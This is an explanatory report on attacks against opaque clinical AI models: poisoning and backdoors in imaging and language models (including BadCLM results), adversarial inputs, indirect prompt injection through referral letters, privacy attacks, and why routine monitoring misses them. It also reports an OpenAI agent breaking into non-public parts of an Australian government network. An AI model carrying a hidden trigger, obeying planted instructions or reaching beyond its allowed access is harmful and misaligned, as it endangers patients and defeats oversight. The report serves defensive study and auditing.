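# Security risks of opaque clinical AI models: attacks that are hard to detect, defences and audits

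## Clinical AI models, opacity and the kinds of attack

A clinical model is an AI model whose output is used in patient care. It may mark a suspected bleed on a brain scan, estimate the chance that someone on a ward will deteriorate overnight, or draft the note that a doctor signs after a consultation. Developers rarely write such a model's rules by hand. Instead, they fit its weights, often millions of numbers, to past examples. The resulting model can work well and still be opaque, meaning that the people responsible for it cannot explain how it came to behave as it does or why it gave a particular output. Opacity matters for security because people can tamper with a model, and if nobody can explain how it works, the tampered model may look just like a sound one.

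### The models in use

Models that read medical images are the best documented group, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorizations up to the end of 2025, including 331 in that year. Radiology made up 77.5% of the 2023–2025 total, down from 85.5% in the three years before. The count covers devices that vendors may sell, whether or not hospitals use them, and a new version of an old product can appear as a second entry.

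Risk scores are calculated from the electronic health record, the hospital's database of diagnoses, test results, drugs and notes. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US acute care hospitals had predictive AI built into that record in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare. Four in five had models from the company that supplied their record system, and around half also ran models from other vendors or models they had built themselves. A single supplier's model can therefore be in use at many hospitals, and an attack that compromised it could affect many of them.

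Language models arrived later and spread quickly. The most common kind listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports that 62.6% of US hospitals on the Epic record system had such a tool by June 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* describes a 2026 survey of health systems in which 68% had adopted AI note-taking and 36% had software that drafts replies to patients' messages.

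An agent runs a language model in a loop, so that the model's output triggers an action, such as a database query or a booking, and the result becomes part of the next input. Regulators have not settled how to treat agents in medicine. The FDA (2026) included them in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with comments open until October 19, 2026.

### One scan, from scanner to clinician

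Suppose a patient has a chest X-ray at a hospital that uses a model to look for lung tumours. The X-ray machine saves the pixels in a file with a header of text fields, such as the patient's name and the machine's settings. The hospital network carries the file to an image archive. A server fetches a copy, rescales the pixels and passes them to the model, which returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, other software moves the X-ray up the radiologist's worklist and marks the suspicious region. The radiologist looks at the X-ray, agrees or disagrees with the model, and writes a report. The report goes into the health record, where other software may use it to calculate a risk score and a language model may summarise it for the next doctor.

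Someone could interfere at almost every point on this route. Months or years before the patient arrived, an outsider or a dishonest insider could have changed the model's training images, or its weights in transit from the vendor. On the day of the scan, an intruder on the network could alter the pixels between scanner and server. An attacker could also put instructions for the language model at the end of the route in the header or a referral letter. Anyone with permission to send the model images and read its scores could use those scores to find out about the patients in its training data.

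An intruder could also raise the threshold without changing the model, or delete the result before it reaches the worklist. The harm to the patient would be the same, but hospital IT departments have long had defences against such intrusions, such as access controls and logs of who changed what. The new problem is attacks that exploit how a model learns from data.

### Four families of attack

The standard reference on those attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies them by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It leaves break-ins to the surrounding computers to ordinary cybersecurity and excludes flaws that cause errors without an attacker. It therefore doesn't cover drift, a change in a model's inputs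 or accuracy over time, for example after a hospital installs a new scanner. For a hospital, the most convenient way to group the attacks is by what the attacker touches.

An attacker can poison a model by inserting or changing training examples (data poisoning) or by changing the model's weights directly (model poisoning). Vassilev and colleagues find model poisoning mainly in supply chains, where a supplier passes on a corrupted component, and in federated learning, where several sites, such as hospitals, train one model together by sending updates to a central server while each keeps its own records. Some poisoning targets a few chosen cases, and some plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A backdoor attack is usually harder than other poisoning because the attacker must influence the training and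 later get the trigger into a patient's scan or record.

An altered-input attack changes the model's input but not the model itself. The change may be crude, such as a false laboratory value typed into the record. An attacker can also compute pixel changes that push the model's score the wrong way but are too faint for a radiologist to see. Researchers call the resulting image an adversarial example, and NIST calls the whole family of altered-input attacks evasion.

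Prompt injection is possible because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel. A doctor's request and the referral letter it concerns reach the model as one stretch of text, so a sentence in the letter can act as a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old database flaw that also comes from mixing commands with data. The attacker may be the person typing, but indirect injection is more worrying in a hospital. In that case, an outsider plants text in a document and an unsuspecting clinician asks the model to read it. If the model is part of an agent, the planted text may lead to an action as well as a bad summary.

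Privacy attacks need only the model's outputs. Membership inference uses them to work out whether the model was trained on a given patient's data. If every patient in the training set came from an HIV clinic, membership reveals the diagnosis. Other privacy attacks reconstruct training records, extract memorised text from a language model, or build a working copy of the model.

These families of attack overlap. A prompt injection can leak patient records, and an attacker can design altered scans by testing them on a copied model. Vassilev and colleagues observe that copying a model is often a step towards another attack.

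### What the attacker can see, and what the hospital can see

White-box access means access to a model's weights and internal values, while black-box access means access only to its inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker more strictly, as someone with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Few real attackers know this much, and the case is studied mainly to test defences against the worst attacks. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users already have. They call the many cases in between gray-box. A gray-box attacker may know a model's design but not its weights, or may hold data that closely resemble the training set, as staff at a second hospital with the same scanners and similar patients might.

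These terms apply to defenders too. A hospital that can reach a vendor's model only through the vendor's software has black-box access to a system it is supposed to supervise. An attacker may have more access if the vendor built its product on a public model, because anyone can download that model's weights and study them at leisure. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which attacks developed on open language models also worked on closed ones. Keeping the weights secret makes a model harder to attack but also harder to inspect.

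### Measuring accuracy

Claims about a clinical model, attacked or not, nearly always rest on a few statistics. The nine patients below are invented.

| Patient | Tumour? | Model's score | Flagged at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.94 | Yes |
| B | Yes | 0.83 | Yes |
| C | Yes | 0.71 | Yes |
| D | No | 0.62 | Yes |
| E | Yes | 0.38 | No |
| F | No | 0.31 | No |
| G | No | 0.20 | No |
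| H | No | 0.12 | No |
| I | No | 0.05 | No |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag, here four of five, or 80%. Both depend on the threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four sick and five healthy patients make twenty pairs, and the model orders all of them correctly except the pair E and D, so the AUROC is 19/20, or 0.95.

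If someone raises the threshold to 0.9, the model flags only patient A and misses the other three tumours, so sensitivity drops to 25%. The AUROC stays at 0.95 because the scores have not changed, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would not notice the problem.

If someone instead alters patient B's X-ray so that the score falls from 0.83 to 0.10, sensitivity becomes 50% and the AUROC becomes 0.75. Among nine patients the damage is obvious if someone knows B has a tumour, but among ten thousand, one missed case would barely change either number. Security researchers therefore also measure the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A model can perform very well on ordinary patients and still have an attack success rate close to 100%, because the two are measured on different inputs.

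### Why an attack on a model is unlike ransomware

Hospital staff probably know ransomware better than any other cyberattack. Criminals encrypt the hospital's files and demand money, and the wards switch to paper. This is an attack on availability. For AI systems, Vassilev and colleagues define such an attack as interference with other people's timely and reliable access to a service. An attack on integrity makes the system misperform in the way the attacker wants while the service keeps running.

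Ransomware attackers have to reveal the attack to demand payment, whereas an integrity attack on a clinical model is most useful to the attacker while nobody notices it. A hospital hit by ransomware knows roughly when the trouble began and can look for a backup from before that date, but after an integrity attack it may not know which version of the model was the last sound one, or which of last year's patients need to be reassessed.

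The contrast has exceptions. Ransomware gangs often steal data quietly before they encrypt anything, and some poisoning reduces a model's accuracy so much that users would almost certainly notice. For that reason, NIST classifies such poisoning as an availability attack in its taxonomy. The attacks that most concern a hospital are those that leave the model giving plausible answers.

It is also less clear who is responsible for noticing an attack. Among the hospitals with predictive AI that Chang and colleagues studied, 66% made a dedicated committee responsible for evaluating it and 60% made department heads responsible. IT staff had a part in 41%, the lowest figure for any group. This division makes sense for judging whether a model helps patients. It is less reassuring when somebody may have tampered with the model, because the people who can recognise an intrusion may not be involved.

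### Where opacity comes from

People call a model a black box for several reasons, and more openness from vendors would remove only one of them. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) adopt the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity, and list deliberate concealment as a further source of opacity.

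Training opacity means that even experts cannot say how the training data produced a model's weights. Learning algorithms are sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including the order of the examples. If a developer trains a skin-lesion classifier twice on the same photographs in a different order, the two runs can end with different weights, and nobody could have worked out either set from the photographs. Nobody can therefore tell from a finished model which examples shaped it, or whether somebody planted a few of them.

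Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why a given input led to a given output, such as why a classifier labelled one lesion malignant and another benign. They can inspect every multiplication the model performed, but there are millions, far too many to hold in mind, and no single one corresponds to a reason that a dermatologist would recognise. Post hoc explanations are accounts of an output that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a map of the pixels that mattered. Researchers disagree about how much these explanations help with inference opacity.

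Vendor secrecy is a matter of business and law. Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the FDA's public list came with summaries of safety and effectiveness but omitted most of what the applicants had submitted. A hospital that relies on the public record to check such a device therefore sees only a small part of what the regulator saw. A contract could require the vendor to disclose more, but training opacity and inference opacity would remain even if the vendor handed over every file it had.

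Opacity does not cause these attacks, and readable models are vulnerable too. Vassilev and colleagues cite poisoning attacks on linear regression and theft of logistic regression models and decision trees, which are among the most readable models. A falsified blood result distorts the output of a ten-line scoring sheet just as it distorts a neural network's. But reviewers may be able to find some kinds of tampering by inspecting a readable model. For example, a reviewer who sees that a patient's postcode lowers a sepsis score can ask who added it.

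Hatherley and colleagues point out that clinicians can have good grounds to rely on a black box they do not understand if they know how reliable it has been, and that human experts often cannot explain their own reasoning accurately either. This argument is strong when errors are accidental, but weaker when an attacker can choose cases in which past reliability is a poor guide. Since readable models can also be attacked, what does opacity add to the danger?

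## Why routine testing and monitoring can miss an attack

Opacity removes one of the checks by which people would notice an attack. It does not create the weakness that an attacker exploits, since readable models are vulnerable too, and a small calculated change to the input can fool even a simple weighted sum. Suppose two hospitals use equally accurate models, one a short scoring formula and the other a neural network, and an attacker has made both models miss the same patients. The harm per month is the same at both hospitals, but someone who reads the formula may notice a term that makes no clinical sense and ask who put it there. Nobody can find the fault by reading the neural network, so the staff have to find it from the model's results, and the harm continues until they do.

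Reading the model does not protect against a falsified input, and a readable formula protects patients only if somebody reads it and acts. For decades, laboratories estimated kidney function with an equation that openly adjusted for race. The adjustment delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until its removal in 2022, as Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) recall in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*.

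### A backdoor in one cancer in fifty

Suppose a hospital sees 200 cancer cases a year and its model detects 90% of them. An attacker has planted a backdoor in the model, and 2% of the cases, or four a year, carry the trigger. The model's sensitivity drops to 10% for those cases.

| | Clean model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity without the trigger | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity with the trigger | 90% | 10% |
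| Sensitivity over all cancers | 90% | 88.4% |
| Expected misses a year | 20 | 23.2 |
| Chance of three or more misses among the four triggered cancers | 0.4% | 95% |

Overall sensitivity falls by 1.6 percentage points, from 90% to 88.4%. The standard error, which measures how far one year's figure typically differs from the true value by chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 points. A clean model would quite often score 88.4% or lower in a given year, so nobody would have reason to investigate.

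The hospital could wait for more data. Say it wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time and catches a real fall to 88.4% with a probability of 80%. The standard formula for the number of cancers it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.884 × 0.116)) / 0.016]² ≈ 2,270.

At 200 a year, that would take 11 years, and the backdoor would cause about 36 extra missed cancers in that time. The hospital would probably have replaced the model long before then.

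The last row of the table shows that, by contrast, one year would usually be enough to detect the attack if somebody looked only at the four triggered cancers. The probability of missing three or more of them is 0.4% for a clean model and 95% for the tampered model. The hospital's records from the first year contain the evidence, but it is hard to know which group to examine.

The hospital could catch a tampered model by checking every group of patients, provided that the trigger matches something in the records. Suppose it records 25 yes-or-no features for each patient, such as sex, smoking and which scanner took the picture. These make 300 pairs. If each pair picked out four cancers a year, a clean model would set off about one false alarm a year. If the hospital tightened the rule and reacted only when the model missed all four, it would expect a false alarm about once in 33 years and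 would still catch the tampered model in 66% of years.

Monitoring the attributes recorded in a database will often miss an attack, because the trigger may be a faint mark in the pixels that no database records. Even a shift in ordinary patient groups can be hard to detect. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes an eye-screening model that developers validate on a mixed population and hospitals then use mostly on one part of it. Monitoring patients' attributes could reveal the change, but often nobody has measured or identified the attributes that matter.

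Testing before use can miss an attack for the same reason. If the attacker adds the trigger only to chosen scans after the model goes live, the hospital's test archive contains no scans with the trigger, and the tampered model can score as well as the clean one. If the trigger is a natural feature that 2% of patients have, a test on 100 patients with cancer will include about two who have it, and missing those two cancers would look like chance errors.

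### Why the truth arrives late

The arithmetic so far assumes that the hospital knows which patients had cancer, but it discovers false alarms much sooner than missed tumours. When the model flags a healthy patient, a doctor orders another scan or a biopsy, which reveals the mistake within weeks. If the model misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees, the patient goes home, and the hospital learns of the miss only when symptoms appear or a later scan shows the tumour. That may happen at another hospital, which may never report back. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed would therefore do better to cause misses than false alarms.

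Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, list further obstacles. Outcomes may take days, weeks or months to emerge, and paying experts to label scans by hand is expensive. Software can label scans automatically, but a change in the patients may cause errors in the labelling software as well as in the model. In their own study, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. This method can hide the model's errors in a hospital where the radiologist sees its output before writing the report. If the model misses a tumour and the radiologist accepts its result, the report records a clear scan and the miss counts as a correct answer.

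Some hospitals may stop having radiologists read every scan. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British discussion of letting software sign off normal X-rays alone, warns that this would end the traditional audits in which departments look for discrepancies between readers. It suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the scans that the software called normal. This is a sensible way to detect a general decline in accuracy, but a weak way to detect a backdoor. The backdoor in the example above makes the software miss 3.6 triggered cancers a year. If radiologists reread 5% of the scans called normal, they would find one of these misses about every five or six years, and they would have no reason to think it was more than an ordinary error.

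Many hospitals do less than this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in US hospitals, reports that 58.1% of a national sample monitored their models after installation in 2024, and most of those had no continuous detection of drift. Hospitals also cannot monitor software they do not know about. In a survey of 250 health care security and AI officials, reported by Bettelheim (2026) in *Health care's emerging risk*, 72% said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from IT. Imprivata, a security company that sells products in this area, commissioned the survey.

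### A failure without an attacker

Errors far larger than 1.6 points can persist in widely used models. In 2018 the record-system company Epic released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system. The AUROC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

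Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model had learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

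Three years passed between the model's release and that publication. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem earlier, but there was no public record of it. If hospitals can use a model for years before anyone publishes evidence that it misses two thirds of cases, the same level of scrutiny is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that affects four patients a year.

The case also helps to separate secrecy from complexity as sources of opacity. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2018 model as a penalized logistic regression, which is essentially a readable weighted sum. Epic kept the model proprietary, and that secrecy alone was enough to keep outsiders from checking the weights. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the use of antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed to the model's poor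 results. An antibiotic order is a sign that a doctor already suspects infection, so an outside reviewer with the list of weights might well have asked why it counted towards an early warning.

Epic's second version, from 2022, outperformed the original in all four US health systems studied, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits. But it is harder to interpret, since it adds up many decision trees, and each health system adjusted it to its own past patients before use. The score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another. Epic said that by August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organizations still ran the original.

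These differences are legitimate, but they make tampering harder to recognise because a hospital has no single correct figure to compare its own against. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations, which is from worse than chance to good, with no attacker involved. The AUROC also depends on how predictions are counted. At Michigan, the second version had an AUROC of 0.82 when Wong, Currey and colleagues judged it once per hospital visit, and 0.75 when they asked whether each individual score predicted sepsis in the next four hours. A quality team that sees its figure fall by several points therefore has many innocent explanations to check before it suspects an attack.

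### Monitoring the inputs instead

Because outcomes arrive late, a hospital can instead monitor the model's inputs and outputs, which doesn't require a diagnosis. Kore and colleagues tested this on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. One program compressed each image into 512 numbers, and the diagnostic model supplied 14 more, one for each type of finding. A statistical test then checked whether a recent batch of X-rays and an older batch could plausibly have come from the same population.

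During the first wave of COVID-19, patients arrived with a pattern of lung damage that had been uncommon, while people with other illnesses stayed away. The average AUROC over the 14 findings hardly changed. The test on images and outputs detected the shift, but with a delay. The AUROC may have stayed steady because the model still performed well on the findings it was trained to detect. But anyone monitoring only the AUROC would have missed a change in the patients that was obvious to radiologists.

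Kore and colleagues then created artificial changes of known size by adding patients of one type. Their test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%, a difference they could not explain. Detection also depended heavily on the number of images. The test detected a 40% increase in male patients with batches of 4,000 images, but its results never came close to statistical significance with batches of 500. A large radiology provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one may need months to take that many.

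A backdoor changes the inputs by far less than this. If the hospital in the example takes 20,000 scans a year and the attacker marks only the four that show cancer, the trigger is in 0.02% of the scans. If the trigger is a natural feature, the inputs do not change, because the hospital was already scanning patients with that feature. Only the model's response to them changes. In the Canadian study, accuracy figures for each disease were more sensitive than averages over all diseases, but they were also very noisy, and the patients affected by a backdoor can span several disease categories.

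*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation study of monitoring across hospitals, surveys several other proposed kinds of monitor. Some combine the image with the text fields in its header. Others use cumulative sum charts, which add up small deviations over time so that a slow decline eventually pushes the total past a threshold. These charts can react earlier than a yearly review, but they still have to detect about three extra misses a year among twenty ordinary ones.

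### Tampering that looks like something else

Even when a monitor raises an alarm, staff have to decide what caused it, and Kore and colleagues knew of no trustworthy automated way to do that. The most likely cause is ordinary change, because it is so common. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organization and found that none kept the performance it had shown at validation. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, drifted in a consistent way across the four. A team that has retrained its model after each new scanner was installed will probably retrain it again when performance next declines, and if the poisoned examples are still in the archive, the new model will learn from them too.

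An attacker can also target patients who are already known to receive worse care. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical pneumonia model that an insider has poisoned so that it misses the disease in one demographic group. Reviewers who notice the gap may reasonably mistake it for a known health care disparity, since biased data produce such gaps unintentionally. Correcting for bias would at least make someone look at the affected patients. But a team looking for bias checks whether the group was too small in the training data rather than who submitted the examples, so it may leave a malicious insider in place.

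### How long an attack might last

Abtahi and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to estimate how long such an attack would go undetected. They drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and constructed eight attack scenarios, including the pneumonia model, a scheduling agent, an organ allocation system and a supplier whose poisoned model reaches up to 200 institutions. They conclude from the studies that an attacker often needs only 100 to 500 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the training set. The studies' experiments took place in laboratories, and many used standard datasets of everyday pictures or text.

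In their summary, Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection typically takes 6 to 12 months, and possibly years where data are scattered or privacy rules limit access. These are expert estimates, and nobody has measured the actual delays. The figures also vary within the paper. One passage puts the delay for a backdoored model that passes validation at 6 to 24 months, while the conclusion gives 12 to 24 months or more. By scenario, the estimates run from 3 to 6 months for the scheduling agent to 3 to 5 years for organ allocation, where few patients and slow outcomes make any pattern hard to see. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three. They rate none as high because that would require direct support from studies relevant to health care.

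The worked example suggests that a single figure for detection time would mean little, because the same backdoor takes one year or eleven years to find, depending on whether somebody thinks to examine the right patients. Detection within 6 to 12 months would require a much cruder attack or a lucky guess. The estimates are useful for warning planners that the delay could be long, but they don't justify a hospital's planning on discovery within the year.

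### Does privacy law get in the way?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes attacks harder to detect. Finding a subtle attack may require comparing many patients' records, sometimes across hospitals, and they say that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restrict this. They call it a paradox that the laws that protect patients also shield the attacker. Vega Barbas, Abtahi and colleagues (2026) put it more strongly in *Veneno digital*, a newspaper article for the Spanish public, where they wrote that the law restricts precisely this kind of large-scale surveillance and correlation of data.

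The journal paper acknowledges, as the newspaper version did not, that both laws let hospitals use patient data to run their services and to protect their security. It cites section 164.512 of the HIPAA regulations and, for the GDPR, Article 6(1)(f) and Article 9(2)(i). It describes the remaining obstacles as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". A hospital has to set up a formal monitoring procedure, document its reasons and ensure that a search for anomalies does not discriminate against patients. According to the paper, many hospitals avoid this work because they fear compliance problems.

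Much of the necessary monitoring also needs no unusual access. The hospital in the example already holds the scans and outcomes of its own 200 patients. If it wanted more data, it could work with other hospitals. Twelve hospitals of the same size, all running the same tampered model, would together see the required 2,270 cancers within a year, as long as the trigger also appeared at the other hospitals. They would only have to share counts. Wong, Currey and colleagues did something similar when they evaluated the sepsis model at each of four health systems and pooled the results without moving patient data between them.

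The privacy argument is stronger in two of the eight scenarios. In one, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics and describe scripted symptoms, so that note-writing software records false histories and later models learn from them. No single visit looks wrong, so investigators would have to search for coordination among identifiable patients, which is far more intrusive than counting errors. The other scenario involves federated learning, where the technical design prevents hospitals from inspecting each other's data, and changing the law would not give them access.

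### Who could gain

Abtahi and colleagues list many possible attackers. An insurer might want a triage model to send fewer patients to expensive care. A drug company might want a decision-support model to favour its products, and a surgeon might want better slots from a scheduling agent. A rival health system could gain from a competitor's failures. Others might want to harm a particular group of patients for ideological reasons, and a state might plant a backdoor in a supplier's model for use in a future conflict. An insider, such as a radiology technician or a research coordinator, would need the least effort because their job already includes adding to the data.

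Patients and litigants could also have motives. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine, who led a study of AI-generated X-rays, told reporters that a fabricated fracture could support a fraudulent lawsuit. He also said that intruders could insert false images into a hospital's records to change diagnoses or cause chaos (*Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, The Straits Times).

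These motives are plausible, but no culprits are known. An attacker who wants chaos benefits when the hospital finds out, and could get a similar result from ransomware with less effort. Secrecy matters most to attackers who profit from a small shift over many decisions, such as a few more prescriptions of one drug, which is also the hardest kind of change to tell from ordinary variation. However, an insurer or a drug company has legal ways to influence care and a great deal to lose from exposure. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that the scheme with paid patients would cost $20,000 to $200,000, which is not much for a company, but several hundred people would also have to keep quiet.

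### Confirmed attacks on models in use

Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that cyberattacks on health care are at unprecedented levels and that radiology departments are among the most exposed. Abtahi and colleagues describe eight scenarios for attacks on the clinical models themselves, but state that these are projections, not documented incidents.

Bettelheim, writing in October 2026, describes two incidents involving AI and health data. In an accidental leak in 2024, a note-taking agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through an old calendar invitation, transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the list, some of whom had left the hospital. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending broke into non-public parts of an Australian government network that held information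 on the country's health programme. Neither incident involved tampering with a model that informs patients' care. Experts in the article say an outsider could take over a doctor's agent by planting instructions, but the article reports no case of this.

Neither work is a systematic search for attacks. Any confirmed cases would more likely be in the device problem reports the FDA collects, public databases of AI incidents, or the files of suppliers and insurers. This report does not establish whether those records contain any.

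A thorough search that found no attacks would be good evidence against frequent, crude ones, since a model that suddenly failed on many patients would attract attention. It would be much weaker evidence against subtle ones. If ten attacks had taken place and each had a 50% chance of being discovered and made public, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.1%. If each had only a 10% chance, the chance of hearing about none would rise to 35%. For a backdoor like the one in the example, the chance of discovery may be even lower. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that hospitals typically report few adverse events with medical devices. Someone who did report a missed tumour might attribute it to a model error or a radiologist's oversight, and would have no reason to suspect an attack.

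## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

A backdoor like the one in the cancer example can enter a model during ordinary training. Suppose a developer trains a tumour detector on 20,000 labelled chest X-rays. Someone with access to the archive has added the same small feature, the trigger, to 200 X-rays that show a tumour and relabelled them "no tumour". The developer's software is sound and the other 19,800 labels are correct.

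At each small step of training, the software runs the model on a batch of images, compares the scores with the labels and works out how to change each weight to bring the two closer. The model gives a poisoned image a high score because it shows a tumour, but the image is falsely labelled as tumour-free, so the error is large. Weakening the model's response to tumours in general would reduce this error, but it would also create errors on the thousands of correctly labelled tumours, and later steps would undo the change. The software can also reduce the error by strengthening any weight that lowers the score when the trigger is present. Later steps don't undo this change, because no correctly labelled image contains the trigger. After enough steps, the model detects tumours as well as a clean model would, except in images with the trigger.

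### The training loss in two parts

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the model's scores are from the labels. With n clean examples and m poisoned ones, it is

L(θ) = 1/(n + m) × [ Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σ ℓ(f(xⱼ + t; θ), y\*) ]

The first sum runs over the clean examples and the second over the poisoned ones. Here θ stands for the model's weights, f for its score and ℓ for the penalty on one wrong score. Each clean input xᵢ has its true label yᵢ, and each poisoned input carries the trigger t and the attacker's label y\*.

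The two sums cover different inputs, so a model can do well on both. For example, a simple model might compute a score z = w·x + v·t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not, and convert z to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). On a clean image t is 0, so v has no effect and the clean part of the loss is the same whether v is 0 or −6. If w·x is 2.5 for a tumour, the model gives it a probability of 92% without the trigger. With the trigger and v = −6, z falls to −3.5 and the probability to 3%.

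A neural network has so many weights that it can usually learn to respond to a trigger without losing much else, even though no weight is set aside for it. The separation between triggered and normal behaviour isn't perfect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a freshly poisoned language model sometimes also reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. More training on clean text soon stopped this, which made the backdoor more precise and harder to find by accident.

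The argument weakens if the trigger is something ordinary patients have, such as an old rib fracture. Training on these patients' correctly labelled images moves v back towards zero, and the attacker has to outweigh that effect.

### A backdoor in a mortality score

In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models that use a patient's notes to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. They fine-tuned four published language models (trained them further for this task) on notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records. They used 14,068 hospital visits for training and 3,107 for testing. Some of the training notes contained a trigger and were labelled with the wrong outcome.

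| Language model | AUROC of the clean model | AUROC of the backdoored model on ordinary notes | Attack success rate on notes with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioRoberta | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

On ordinary notes, the backdoor lowered AUROC by at most 0.01, and one model scored 0.03 higher with it. A hospital that compared the clean and backdoored versions on its own patients would have no reason to prefer the clean one.

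In a further test on ClinicalBERT, Lyu and colleagues reached a 90% attack success rate in both directions, turning predicted deaths into survivals and the reverse. The death-to-survival figure probably overstates the trigger's effect. In the test set, 88.4% of visits ended with the patient alive, so a model that always predicted survival would have been right 88.4% of the time. The model with the death-to-survival backdoor was right 89.5% of the time on ordinary notes, so it probably classed many dying patients as survivors even without the trigger. The survival-to-death result is better evidence. That model was right 89.1% of the time on ordinary notes, so it can have predicted death for at most 12% of survivors without the trigger, compared with about 90% with it.

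Lyu and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that made some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which words influence one another, concentrate on the trigger. Only someone who runs the training can do that, so the experiment fits a dishonest supplier better than a clerk who can only slip notes into an archive. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) tested three other types of model on health records. The trigger caused missed detections and false alarms more often as the proportion of poisoned records rose, and the altered records were hard to tell from the originals.

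### False labels aimed at one group of patients

An attacker who can change labels but not images can still choose which patients to harm. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested in the laboratory roughly the pneumonia scenario that Abtahi and colleagues imagine. They used 26,684 public chest X-rays, some with signs of pneumonia, and targeted 17 groups of patients, defined by sex, age or both, one at a time. For each group, they changed between 0% and 100% of the pneumonia labels to "no finding", trained a model on the altered data and tested it on X-rays with unaltered labels. The attack needed no separate trigger, because membership of the targeted group served as one.

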